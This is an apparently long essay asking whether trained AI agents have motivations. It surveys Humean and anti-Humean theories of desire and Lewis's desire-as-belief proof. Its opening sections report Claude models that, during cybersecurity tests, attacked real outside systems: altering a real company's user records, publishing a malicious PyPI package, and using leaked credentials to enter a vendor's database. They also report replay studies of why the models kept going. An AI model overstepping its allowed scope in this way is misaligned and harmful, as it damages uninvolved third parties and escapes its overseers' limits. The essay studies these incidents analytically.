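# Do trained AI agents have motivations, and does the answer matter for alignment?

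## What are we asking when we ask whether an AI agent has motivations?

An AI agent is a computer system that works towards an outcome over many steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last. People who build and use such agents readily describe them in the language of motivation, saying that an agent wants to win the game or is trying to fix the bug. Philosophers have argued since David Hume, in the eighteenth century, about what human motivation is and whether anyone ever acts without a desire. The dispute also matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, because one of its best-known arguments for expecting danger from advanced AI starts from what an agent with goals would do.

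In 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and examined them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model is given a fictional scenario and must break into a target machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack.

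Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its assigned target, found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and downloaded and altered that company's user records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's database. An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down. It searched for the target on the internet, broke into an unrelated company's system, and stopped once it identified the company as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abort the task, but the abort command did not work. The model tried to abort seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a third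 party's machine.

Anthropic's view of these incidents changed over the summer. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30 before the Opus 4.6 case came to light, described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic said then that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise, and that none had been "pursuing a goal of its own". By September it had concluded that the models read the evidence with a bias towards carrying on, and that they were reckless, meaning that they tended to keep trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm. It also regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", but it still found no goals beyond the assigned task.

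### A motive or a pattern

Both accounts rely on the verb "pursue". When a court calls a driver reckless, it usually means that the driver wanted to get somewhere, saw the risk to other people and went ahead. Calling a model reckless could mean the same, or it could mean only that the model kept acting towards the flag as signs of harm accumulated. A "propensity" is, on its face, the second of these, which claims less about the model.

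Some of the evidence suggests more than a bare pattern. Mythos 5 needed a PyPI account for its plan, an email address for the account and a phone number for the email address. When it could not get a free number, it tried to find money to buy one, failed, and then went back a step and found an email provider that would do. When people say that someone is after something, they usually point to this kind of behavior, in which the means change but the end stays fixed. The evidence from the research model is more controlled. Anthropic replayed the part of the run in which that model was testing whether the internet was real, but this time gave it only unambiguous signs that the internet was real. In every replay, the model refrained from attacking the real targets and looked for other, simulated targets that might hold the flag. It was still pursuing the flag, but it changed its means in response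 to the new information.

A second set of results points away from a motive. Researchers replayed Mythos 5's run with a reminder, inserted shortly before harmful actions, that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next turn, in 55% when one of its own turns came in between, and in 40% when three did. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects that it also affected how the model interpreted new evidence. On this explanation, the model continues because of its own recent turns, not because it favours some outcome. Momentum explains well why the model carried on but poorly why it switched from phone numbers to email providers, so it is probably only part of the explanation.

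In another replay, Anthropic told the research model that it could end the task with a command, without penalty, if it gave a valid reason. The model quit every time within four turns of finding its target gone. Together with the Opus 4.6 version's eight attempts to abort, this is evidence against anything like a craving for the flag that persists once a model has permission to stop. If these models had a desire at all, it may have been something closer to a desire to do what the assignment required.

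We also can't infer what an agent wanted from what it did unless we know what it believed. If Mythos 5 believed PyPI was simulated, publishing the package was a step in solving a puzzle, but if it believed PyPI was real, it gave very little weight to the safety of strangers. The evidence about what it believed conflicts. In its written reasoning, the model mostly called its surroundings a simulation. But when separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown the outputs from the run one at a time, without the history, they judged that 79% probably came from real systems. The original model had clearly labelled about 1% that way. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

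METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, uses "motive" with the same ambiguity. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sorts evidence under means, motive and opportunity, and "motive" there covers whether agents might attempt harmful actions, which is a question about conduct. Later, after OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, METR asked for investigations into the underlying "motives" that drove such misbehaviour and how training had given rise to them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Motives in this second sense must be inside the system, because training produces them and they drive behaviour.

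### Behaviour, inner states and feeling

Someone who asks whether Mythos 5 wanted the flag may be asking whether it behaved as if it did, whether some state inside it played the role that a desire plays in a person, or whether it felt a desire for the flag. These questions can have different answers.

Behaving as if one wanted something can be a very low bar. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the complaint that a car "didn't want to start this morning" as an example of people reading human motives into machinery. If the battery is flat, describing the car as not wanting to start doesn't help anyone predict what it will do. Once someone jump-starts it, the car won't find another way to avoid running. An agent that keeps finding new ways to reach the same outcome clears a higher bar, and describing it as wanting that outcome helps an observer predict what it will do next.

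Whether anything inside the agent matches the description is a separate question. Most sides of the debate agree that a desire is a state that disposes its bearer to bring something about, given its beliefs, but philosophers dispute what else a desire requires. The looser term "desire-like state" covers any internal state that plays at least part of that role, whether or not it is conscious or a real desire. Two systems could behave alike even if one represents the flag and weighs its options against that representation, while the other runs through a vast stock of learned responses that never represent the flag as a target.

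Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models literally have beliefs and desires or whether such talk is "at best an elaborate metaphor". They divide the problem into whether models have internal representations of the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They find quite strong evidence for the first but think the evidence for the second is still inconclusive. Interpretationists, however, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them best explains its behaviour, so for them a good enough account of the behaviour also settles whether the desires are real.

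People often pursue goals without much feeling. Bostrom objects to calling an AI system's instrumental goals "drives" because the word suggests a felt urge that willpower can sometimes resist. Many people reliably fill out their tax returns, but we don't usually say they have a drive to do it. An AI agent could likewise have a goal, and cause a lot of trouble in reaching it, without feeling anything. The discussion below covers behaviour and inner states but not feeling. Here, "motivation" means whatever internal state or process explains why an agent pursues one outcome rather than another, whether or not that state is a desire.

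### How the agents are made

Engineers build these agents in two main ways, which now overlap. The older way is reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error. For example, a small cart might sit in a corridor of three squares, with a charging point beyond the third. At each step the cart rolls left or right. The engineer writes a program that assigns each move a number, called the reward, which is 1 if the cart reaches the charger and 0 otherwise. The cart's policy is its rule for choosing a move in each square, and it starts out random.

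Many such systems also learn a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from each situation. After each move the training program nudges the estimate for the square the cart has just left:

new V(s) = V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the estimate for the old square, V(s′) is the estimate for the new one and r is the reward for the move. The learning rate α sets how much the estimate changes, and the discount γ makes later reward count for less. If α is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and all estimates start at 0, the third square's estimate rises to 0.5 the first time the cart rolls from there to the charger. The next time the cart rolls from the second square to the third, the second square's estimate rises to 0.225, although that move earned no reward. Meanwhile, the training program shifts the policy towards moves that lead to more reward and higher estimates. Once the cart reliably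 rolls right, the estimates settle at 1 for the third square, 0.9 for the second and 0.81 for the first.

Reward in this sense is a number in a training program, and the cart need not experience it as pleasant. After training, the engineer can delete the reward calculation and the cart will still roll to the charger. Whether the policy or the value function then counts as a desire is as much a philosophical question as an engineering one.

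Language model agents are first trained to predict text. In this phase, called pretraining, as Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, the developer gives a model the beginning of an existing passage, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it computes, to make the true continuation more likely. For example, given the first line of *Anna Karenina* up to "unhappy in its own", the model learns to assign a higher probability to "way". The resulting model predicts text well but is a poor assistant. In a later phase, people or other AI systems rate the model's responses, and training makes highly rated kinds of response more probable.

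Developers also apply reinforcement learning to whole tasks, such as repairing software. The policy is then the language model, the situation is the text so far, and the action is whatever the model writes next. The choice of what to reward affects behavior relevant to the incidents. Anthropic describes deliberately impossible training tasks in which a model earns reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic left early versions of these tasks out of the training of the released Mythos 5, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake.

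Developers turn the model into an agent by placing it in a loop. The model writes some reasoning and then a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. A surrounding program carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 such actions in its run. When the text grows too long for the model to take in, the program replaces much of it with a shorter version, which is called compaction. Some agents also keep notes for themselves in files.

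In an ordinary run the parameters stay fixed, so whatever keeps the agent on course from one step to the next depends heavily on the accumulated text. In its answers to Anthropic's follow-up questions, Mythos 5 almost never acknowledged late in the run that its actions might affect real systems. Immediately after the second compaction of its text, it did so in about 40% of answers, with the same parameters and task. If editing the text can change a model's stated beliefs, it might also change a desire-like state, and anyone looking for one would have to examine the text as well as the inside of the network.

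### Goals, desires and the convergence thesis

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve another goal. In Mythos 5's run, the email address was a means to the account, the account to the package, and the package to the flag. It is less clear that the flag was the final goal. Getting it may have been a means of completing the assignment or of doing as the prompt asked, and any of these final goals would have produced the same conduct for most of the run.

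Two views about desire, and one thesis about goals, bear on what to make of such a chain.

According to the Humean theory of motivation, every action requires both a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Beliefs alone, including beliefs about what is good or right, never move anyone to act.

On the anti-Humean view, some beliefs or judgements, such as those about what one ought to do, can move an agent without a prior desire. A person might keep an inconvenient promise simply because they judge that they ought to, and any desire to keep it would come from that judgement.

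According to Bostrom's version of the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. On this view, a machine built to count the grains of sand on a beach and one built to calculate the digits of pi would both have a reason to avoid being switched off, since that would stop their work.

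## Does every action need a desire?

A machine that counts sand has a reason to protect its power supply, in the sense that the count will stop if the power does, but the machine may contain nothing that would move it to do so. Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, which explain why someone acted. Suppose you water a houseplant without realising that it is plastic. Your motivating reason is your desire for the plant to live and your belief that water would help, although nothing counted in favour of watering it. If a fire starts in the basement while you are asleep, you have a normative reason to leave the house but no motivating reason.

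The dispute below is about the Humean theory of motivation, which covers only motivating reasons, the ones that move people to act. Another Humean doctrine is about normative reasons, and says that what we have reason to do depends on what we want. Someone can accept one and reject the other. For example, you might think that everyone has a reason to save a drowning stranger, whatever they want, and also that nobody ever dives in without wanting something.

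### Reason as the slave of the passions

Hume wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". Neil Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, finds two claims behind this line. The first is that beliefs and desires are "distinct existences", so having a belief never guarantees having a desire. Two people may both believe that the last bus leaves at eleven, though only one wants to catch it. The second is that reasoning can find the means to something a person already wants, but cannot produce a desire from beliefs alone.

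Hume argued that moral judgements influence what people do and reason alone can't, so the rules of morality are not conclusions of reason. Many philosophers find that conclusion hard to accept, and some reject his theory of motivation to avoid it.

The best-known modern argument for the theory, in Michael Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), relies on the idea of direction of fit. If a map shows a bridge that isn't there, the map is wrong and someone should redraw it, but if an engineer's plan shows the same bridge, the plan may be fine and someone should build the bridge. Beliefs are like the map and desires are like the plan. Smith argues that anyone with a motivating reason has a goal, that having a goal means being in a state that the world must fit, and that being in such a state is desiring. A belief has the opposite direction of fit, so it can't supply the goal, though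 the person still needs a belief about how to reach it.

States of mind don't literally aim at anything, so Smith has to explain the metaphor. He does so by describing how beliefs and desires differ in their causes and effects. *A State of Besire* (2021) contrasts this approach with attempts to explain direction of fit through norms of reasoning. On his account, a belief tends to disappear when the person perceives that it is false, while a desire tends to persist when the person perceives that it is unsatisfied. If you believe there is milk in the fridge, seeing none usually ends the belief, but if you want there to be milk, you will usually go on wanting it and may go out to buy some.

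Law objects in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* that desires can also fade when the world doesn't match them. Someone who has lived with poor health for years may stop wanting anything better. Smith can answer that a tendency allows exceptions, but then direction of fit sorts mental states less neatly. In a harsher reply, *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), Philip Pettit held that Smith had failed to bring out the central issue between the two sides, and that the arguments would not have settled it in the Humeans' favour.

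Even if Smith's argument shows that every action involves a state that the world must fit, the anti-Humean can reply in two ways. A belief might have produced that state, in which case the motivation started with the belief. Or the state might be both a belief and a desire.

### Can reasoning produce a new desire?

Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, tries to close off the possibility that a belief produced the desire. His version of the Humean theory has two parts:

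- **The Desire-Belief Theory of Action:** every action needs a desire, and the only other mental state it can need is a means-end belief.
- **Desire Out? Desire In!:** reasoning can end in a changed desire only if a desire was among its premises.

If you want to swim in the sea and learn that a certain train goes to the coast, you may then want to catch that train. Your desire to swim is one of the premises of this reasoning, and your new desire to catch the train is its conclusion. According to Sinhababu, all practical reasoning works like this, so every desire produced by reasoning ultimately traces back to a desire that reasoning didn't produce.

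The second thesis matters because of a puzzle that Smith set out in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Moral judgements seem to be beliefs, and they also seem able to motivate people by themselves. But if beliefs can't motivate anyone by themselves, then nobody can make a moral judgement, which is absurd. Smith's solution is that beliefs can produce desires. A rational person who comes to believe that they would want to do something if they were fully rational may start to want to do it. Every action still has a desire behind it, so Smith counts as a Humean by his own definition.

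Sinhababu (2018), in *Précis of Humean Nature*, accuses Smith of "betraying Hume to the Kantians", because if beliefs about reasons can create and destroy desires, then the passions are the slaves of reason. Sinhababu instead denies that moral beliefs motivate by themselves. The belief that lying is wrong stops you from lying only if you also have a suitable desire, such as a desire not to do wrong. Sinhababu seems right about Hume, so "Humean" covers two quite different positions. Smith's is largely compatible with the anti-Humean view that moral beliefs can start a chain of motivation.

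Thomas Nagel had already argued for such chains in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He distinguishes unmotivated desires, such as hunger, which come over us, from motivated desires, which we reach by deciding and deliberating. He grants that whenever people act intentionally, they in some sense want to do what they do. But with a motivated desire, this may be true only because some consideration has moved them. Suppose you realise you will need a visa next spring and fill in the form today. You wanted to fill it in, but on Nagel's view, recognising that you will need the visa can explain both the wanting and the act.

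A Humean has to find an earlier desire. In the visa case that is easy, because you presumably want to travel. Stephen Darwall's example of Roberta is harder. Roberta learns about other people's suffering, reacts with shock and dismay, and forms a desire to help them. Darwall thinks her beliefs alone produced the desire. Sinhababu replies that her shock and dismay are a sign that she was already averse to suffering, because people feel displeasure when they get vivid evidence of something they are averse to, but not when they learn a fact they don't care about.

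This is a good answer to the case as Darwall describes it, but it depends on Roberta's feelings. She might instead have read the figures, felt little, and set up a monthly donation because she thought she should. A Humean could still say that she had a desire beforehand, because Hume allowed for "calm" passions that move people strongly without much disturbance. But her feelings would no longer support that description over Darwall's.

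The same issue comes up with the feeling of obligation. People who keep a promise out of duty often say that they didn't want to keep it, and Kantian philosophers take this as a sign that the motivation came from a belief about duty. Sinhababu observes that such people also feel anxious when it seems they will have to break the promise, and relieved when they find a way to keep it. They keep thinking about the person they made it to, and meeting that person's eyes intensifies all of this. Fear of spiders has similar effects, so he concludes that the feeling of obligation comes from an aversion, which he counts as a kind of desire. Anti-Humeans could say that beliefs about duty have these effects too, but then they would need two kinds of mental state with the same properties, where the Humean needs only one.

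David Lewis gave the Humean a different answer. In *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted 1999), he imagines you voting on which of two candidates a philosophy department should hire. Neiss is an old friend of yours and pleasant to work with. Meane is awful but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good overall. The anti-Humean says that your belief moved you against your desires. Lewis replies that some desires are warm, like your desire to have Neiss as a colleague, and others are cold, like your desire to hire the best candidate. The Humean theory allows either kind to move you.

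Ordinary speech gives Lewis some support. *How verbal reports of desire may mislead* points out that people may deny wanting to go to work when they mean only that they don't enjoy it. If pressed, they would admit they want to go because they want to pay the rent.

But allowing cold desires invites an old complaint. Critics say that if "desire" means any state that can cause action together with a means-end belief, then it is trivial that every action needs one. Sinhababu accepts this and adds that desires also cause pleasure and displeasure, direct attention, and grow stronger when a person vividly imagines their objects. With these additions, the theory could turn out to be false. If you voted for Meane with no anxiety about making an unfair choice and no relief at having made the right one, Lewis would still call your motive a desire, but Sinhababu would lack his main evidence that it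 was one. Which notion is better depends on what makes a state a desire, which philosophers also dispute.

Intentions raise a similar difficulty. Michael Bratman argued that an intention can't just be a desire plus a belief, because intentions have a special role in planning. If you intend to go to the library tomorrow, you start working out how to get there. Sinhababu analyzes this intention as a desire to go and a belief that a situation will arise in which a certain action, such as boarding a bus, would make you more likely to get there. Believing that the situation had arrived would also have to motivate you to act at once, without further reasoning. He explains the planning by arguing that desire affects attention, so wanting to be at the library makes you think about buses. This works well for a trip you are looking forward to, but for a plan you keep to after losing interest in it,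 he would have to find another desire, perhaps an aversion to letting someone down.

### Could one state be both a belief and a desire?

In *Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?* (1978), a standard anti-Humean text, John McDowell argues that the way a person sees a situation can be enough to move them to act. Suppose a manager humiliates a junior colleague in a meeting, and one person speaks up while another doesn't. A Humean will probably say that both saw the same thing and only one of them cared. McDowell thinks they saw it differently. He argues that a kind person sees the situation as one that calls for speaking up, and that nobody can fully see it that way and remain unmoved. We can still say the person who spoke up had a desire to help, but on his view this only records how they saw the situation.

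McDowell also holds that moral requirements "silence" other considerations, an idea that Bakhurst's *Categorical Moral Requirements* (2022) defends. A merely self-controlled person might speak up despite worrying about losing a promotion. For the fully virtuous person, the promotion doesn't count as a reason to stay quiet. Some philosophers who otherwise agree that virtue differs from self-control find this implausible. *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* explains that they think virtue can involve a real loss, and that they distinguish it from self-control by whether the person feels conflicting motives.

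Humeans can accept much of what McDowell says about perception. If desires direct attention, as Sinhababu holds, then people who care about their colleagues will notice things that others miss, such as a forced laugh or a sudden silence. The two people at the table would see the meeting differently because their desires differ. McDowell must reply that the desire doesn't come before the perception. It's hard to think of a case that would decide between these accounts, because they agree about what the kind person notices and does.

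Philosophers call a state that is both a belief and a desire a "besire". Smith's version of direction of fit seems to rule out besires, because one state can't both disappear and persist. When you see that the door is open, a belief that it is shut should tend to disappear, while a desire that it be shut should tend to persist. But defenders of besires can say that the belief and the desire are about different propositions. A single state could be both a belief that you ought to shut the door and a desire to shut it. Seeing the door open is no evidence against the belief that you ought to shut it, so the state can persist and move you to shut the door.

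The more serious objection is that people seem able to keep the belief while losing the motivation. People with depression sometimes say that they still think they should call their friends or look for work, but no longer feel motivated to. If the belief can survive without the motivation, the two look like separate states, as Hume thought. A follower of McDowell can answer that depression also clouds how the person sees their situation, so the remaining belief is not quite the one they had before. That may be right in some cases, but it would be more convincing if there were evidence, other than the lost motivation, that the belief had changed.

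In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, Alex Gregory defends the simpler view that wanting to do something just is believing that you have a normative reason to do it. If you have lost your scarf and believe this gives you a reason to buy another, you want to buy another. The reason needn't be a moral one, and it needn't outweigh the reasons against. Gregory's view easily solves the puzzle about moral judgement. Moral judgements can be beliefs and still motivate people, even if only desires motivate, because some beliefs are desires. The view also explains why desires respond to evidence. If a friend offers you a spare plane ticket to China, you decide whether you want it by thinking about what there is to see and eat there.

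Hunger looks like a counterexample, since people feel hungry whatever they think they have reason to do. Gregory distinguishes the feeling of hunger from the desire to eat. They usually occur together, but someone on a religious fast may feel hungry without wanting to eat, and a polite guest may want to eat without feeling hungry. On his account, a hungry person usually takes the feeling as a reason to eat.

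Weakness of will is harder for Gregory's view to accommodate. His example is Sally, a smoker who knows she has very good reasons to quit but keeps smoking. He answers that Sally does want to quit, which is why her situation is frustrating, but her desire doesn't motivate her enough. He compares desire to beer, which can make people drunk but doesn't always do so.

A Humean can accept that Sally wants to quit and still deny that this desire is the same thing as her belief about her reasons. On Sinhababu's account, the stronger a desire is, the more it motivates, given the person's beliefs about how to satisfy it. Sally may be completely convinced that her reasons to quit are excellent and still light another cigarette. If her belief stays the same while her motivation varies from day to day, something other than the belief must explain the variation, and a Humean would expect that to be a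 desire. Gregory could instead explain it by tiredness or habit. He can keep his view because he separates desire from motivation, but knowing what someone wants, in his sense, then helps us less in predicting what they will do.

### Lewis's argument about belief in goodness

After the hiring case, Lewis tried to refute a precise version of the anti-Humean view, on which a rational person desires something exactly as strongly as they believe it would be good. He showed that this conflicts with the standard theory of how rational people change their minds. His 1988 proof is complicated. The simpler proof in his 1996 sequel runs as follows.

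Let A be an act, say visiting your sister on Sunday, and let G be the proposition that A is good. Write C(G) for your credence in G, meaning how probable you think it is, and V(A) for how strongly you desire A, on a scale from 0 to 1. The view Lewis attacks is then

V(A) = C(G)

for every act and every rational state of mind. Write C(G|A) for the probability of G given that A is true. If you learn that you will in fact visit your sister, the standard rule, known as Bayesian updating, makes C(G|A) your new credence in G. The equation must still hold, so your desire for the visit must now equal C(G|A). Lewis also assumes that merely learning that A is true doesn't change how much you desire it. Your desire before and after must therefore be the same, which gives

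C(G|A) = C(G).

A and G must be independent. They must also stay independent whatever you learn, since the view is supposed to hold for every rational state of mind. This second requirement fails. Suppose you start by giving equal probability to the four combinations of A and G, and then a reliable friend tells you that you will visit your sister, or that visiting her would be good, or both.

| Combination | Probability before | Probability after learning "A or G" |
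|---|---|---|
| A and G | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A but not G | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| G but not A | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 0 |

Before you hear from your friend, the probability of G is 1/2, both on its own and given A. Afterwards, G is true in two of the three remaining combinations, so its probability is 2/3. A is also true in two of the three, but G is true in only one of those two, so the probability of G given A is still 1/2. The two probabilities now differ, so A and G are no longer independent.

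Your friend has ruled out the case in which you stay at home and the visit would have been no good. This makes it more likely that the visit would be good, but it doesn't change the probabilities of what happens if you go. In the decision theory that Lewis uses, how much you desire A is the average value of the ways things could be if A is true, weighted by how probable each is given A. As long as the value you put on each complete outcome stays fixed, this average is still 1/2 after your friend's news, but according to the equation it should be 2/3. Lewis concludes that we should give up the equation and keep the rule for updating.

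The simplest repair is the one Price (1989) proposed in *Defending desire-as-belief*, which is to change the equation to V(A) = C(G|A), so that your desire for A should match your credence in G given A. In the example, both sides stay at 1/2. On Campbell's (2017) reconstruction in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, Lewis thought Price's equation amounted to a much stronger view, on which there is a single objective good and all rational people with the same beliefs must have the same desires. Lewis didn't try to refute that view, but said it was "not the right form of anti-Humeanism".

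Campbell thinks this kind of answer overlooks the possibility that each person measures value by their own standard, so that two people with the same beliefs about the world could still want different things. This solves the mathematical problem. But a Humean will ask what makes a particular standard yours rather than mine, and the obvious answer is that we want different things.

Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, keep Lewis's original equation and question whether G stays the same. The word "I" refers to whoever uses it, and the meaning of "good" might also depend on the speaker's state of mind. On some theories, "this is good" means roughly "I approve of this". When you learn something and your attitudes shift, the sentence "the visit is good" may then express a new proposition. The old proposition now has probability 2/3, but the new one may have probability 1/2, as the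 equation requires.

Lewis anticipated this move and thought it too easy, since for almost any strength of desire, some proposition has the matching probability. Hájek and Pettit reply that respectable ethical theories give independent reasons for the move. Many consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, say that the right act is the one with the best expected results according to the agent's credences. If so, new evidence changes which proposition "this is right" expresses.

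The problem with this reply is that if "good" means that I approve, you don't contradict me when you say "no, it isn't". Hájek and Pettit answer that people may assume their minds work alike, and so take a difference in attitude as a sign that someone has made a mistake. They then have something to argue about, although each could still be saying something true.

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, object to the kind of news Lewis relies on. They divide each possible state of the world into a factual part and an evaluative part, and let a person's credences about the two be independent. Purely factual news then leaves the evaluative credences unchanged. If you hear about a rail strike and the probability that you will visit your sister falls from 1/2 to 1/5, the probability that the visit would be good stays at 1/2, both overall and given that you go. Your friend's message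 was different because it mixed a fact with an evaluation. Their example of such a mixture is "not both A and G". Starting again from equal probabilities, learning this would lower the probability of G to 1/3, and the probability of G given A to zero.

Bradley and List accept that mixed news can create a correlation between A and G, but they see no reason to assume that learning A would then leave your desire for A unchanged. If your going is evidence that going is good, you might well want it more once you know you will go. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, raises a related doubt. Lewis's proof assumes that a rational person could update on any proposition, but Williams thinks it isn't obvious that we can learn a purely factual proposition such as A without changing any of our views about what is good.

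Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, go further and argue that Lewis's assumption contradicts the decision theory he was using. In the standard version of that theory, the value of a proposition is the value of learning that it is true. The more certain you already are of it, the less you learn from being told it, so its value moves towards that of an empty truth such as "either it will rain or it won't". Learning A therefore generally changes V(A), contrary to Lewis's assumption. This undermines his proof, but Bradley and Stefánsson go on to refute, without his assumption, every version of the view he was attacking on which things are simply good or not good.

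Versions of the view that desires follow beliefs about value do better when they allow degrees of goodness. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, suggested that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness. He argued that this is consistent with decision theory and that both Humeans and anti-Humeans should accept it. Nissan-Rozen, in *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis*, later showed that Broome's proposal and three other reasonable conditions can all be true only in trivial cases. How closely desires could follow beliefs about value is therefore still an open mathematical question.

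Whether or not Lewis's proof succeeds, it will settle less about motivation than he hoped. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that his equation describes what rational people would want, not what moves them. Smith accepted that rationality may require certain beliefs and desires to go together, so a Humean could accept the equation. An anti-Humean could reject it, since a belief might produce a desire without matching it in strength. Someone who thinks you voted for Meane because of a belief about what was best can therefore accept Lewis's whole proof.

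### What holds of humans and what holds of any agent

Sinhababu defends his theory as an empirical claim about human psychology, and he does not think it is a necessary truth about agents. Part of his evidence is that people feel anxious about a broken promise and shocked at others' suffering. These feelings suggest that desires are at work in those who have them, but they are little evidence about an agent that lacks them. His evidence from depression and weakness of will suggests that people can hold a moral belief without being motivated to act on it. That leaves open whether someone could build an agent whose moral beliefs always motivate it.

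The anti-Humean cases of Nagel, Darwall and McDowell are also about people, but if even one person has acted on a belief without any prior desire, then not every possible agent needs one. Sinhababu could be right about every human action, and there could still be other agents moved solely by a judgement about what they ought to do. Even if such agents are possible, it doesn't follow that such a judgement would restrain an AI system.

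Smith's argument from direction of fit, by contrast, would apply to any agent with goals, because its premises are about what it is to have a goal. That would include a sand-counting machine, if the machine really has the goal of counting sand. But the desire the argument establishes need not involve any feeling, and the argument doesn't rule out that the desire came from a belief or is itself a belief. Gregory can't limit his view to humans either, because it is a claim about what desires are. He therefore has to answer the objection that animals want things without having beliefs about normative reasons.

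Lewis's argument also applies to any agent with precise credences and values that revises its beliefs by Bayesian updating, whatever it is made of. Humans don't fit that description very well. Byrne and Hájek (1997) note in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* that an anti-Humean could escape the argument by saying that it covers only highly idealised agents. This reply would let the anti-Humean keep the link between desire and belief in goodness for humans, but not for an agent close enough to the ideal.

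## What makes an internal state a desire?

Someone who wants a cup of tea will usually make one if they have time. The thought of tea pleases them and keeps coming back, and having some seems good to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), many theories of desire treat one of these effects as essential and the others as things that only tend to accompany it. In people the effects mostly occur together, so the choice of theory rarely changes who counts as wanting tea. An AI system might show only one of them, and then whether it counts as having a desire would depend on the theory.

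### Desire as a disposition to act

The most widely held theory ties desire to action. In its simplest version, wanting something is being disposed to do things that bring it about. This counts too many dispositions as desires, since a person who stutters is disposed to stutter but doesn't want to. Robert Stalnaker's 1984 definition takes the person's beliefs into account. On this definition, you desire something if you are disposed to do what would usually achieve it if your beliefs were true. If you walk to the library to return a book and find the library closed, the walk can still express a desire to return the book, because it would have worked if you had been right about the opening hours. Stuttering doesn't express a desire to stutter, because it doesn't depend on what the person believes would produce a stutter.

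The definition suggests testing for a desire by changing what an agent believes about the means and seeing whether its actions change to serve the same end. Pineda-Oliva (2021), in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, uses a similar idea to separate desires from habits. His habit of pacing when he answers the phone is always the same response to the same cue, whereas his desire to visit Canada in August could lead to many different actions, depending on the circumstances. He also widens Stalnaker's "beliefs" to include perceptions and memories, so that a dog can have desires. And since a disposition can exist without producing any behaviour, he can want to visit Canada while he is asleep.

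Dennis Stampe gave a counterexample to the view that wanting something is being disposed to do what you think will bring it about. A nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will produce a double fault, and the belief itself makes her serve that way. She has the disposition, but she doesn't want a double fault. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau reply that a desire is a state whose biological function is to produce actions that satisfy it. The tennis player's belief has no such function. AI systems have no biology, so a defender of this reply would probably have to ask what training selected a state to do, which is harder to find out than what the state does now.

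The dispositional account also seems to leave out desires that nobody can act on. You might want a committee to decide in your favour regardless of what you do, or wish you had never been born. *Whimsical Desires* (2007) concludes from such cases that wanting something need not involve any disposition to act. Pineda-Oliva answers that someone who wants the temperature to drop would try to lower it if they came to believe they could. That answer works for the temperature, but it's less clear what anyone would do if they came to believe they could arrange never to have been born. A defender of the account may prefer to call this a wish rather than a desire. The label matters little if the aim is to predict what an agent will do.

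### Desire as the best explanation of behaviour

Interpretationists attribute desires to a system based on its behaviour, not on whether it has a particular inner state. For Donald Davidson, desires belong to the whole organism, which has them if its behaviour makes enough sense as that of an agent taking suitable means to its ends. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" involves predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as such an agent. Someone playing chess against a computer can't work out its next move from the circuitry, but can often predict it by assuming that the computer wants to win and knows the rules. If such predictions succeed reliably, Dennett sees no further question about whether the computer really wants to win.

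A functionalist such as David Lewis would also require an internal state that causes enough of the effects we associate with wanting. The difference matters for a chess computer that looks up every position in an enormous table of good moves. If it plays exactly like a computer that compares possible futures, an interpretationist who goes only by behaviour must say that both want to win. Many people find this hard to accept, because nothing in the table seems to be aimed at winning. An interpretationist can answer that no physical machine could hold a big enough table, so any real system that plays this well in unfamiliar positions must be doing more than looking up moves.

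A more practical problem is that several interpretations can fit the same behaviour. A woman who leaves her umbrella at home may want to stay dry and believe it won't rain, or she may expect rain and enjoy getting wet. We choose the first interpretation because we assume she wants roughly what other people want. That assumption is much weaker for an unfamiliar kind of system, so an interpreter would need to see it behave in many more situations before settling on one interpretation.

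### Desire as what drives learning

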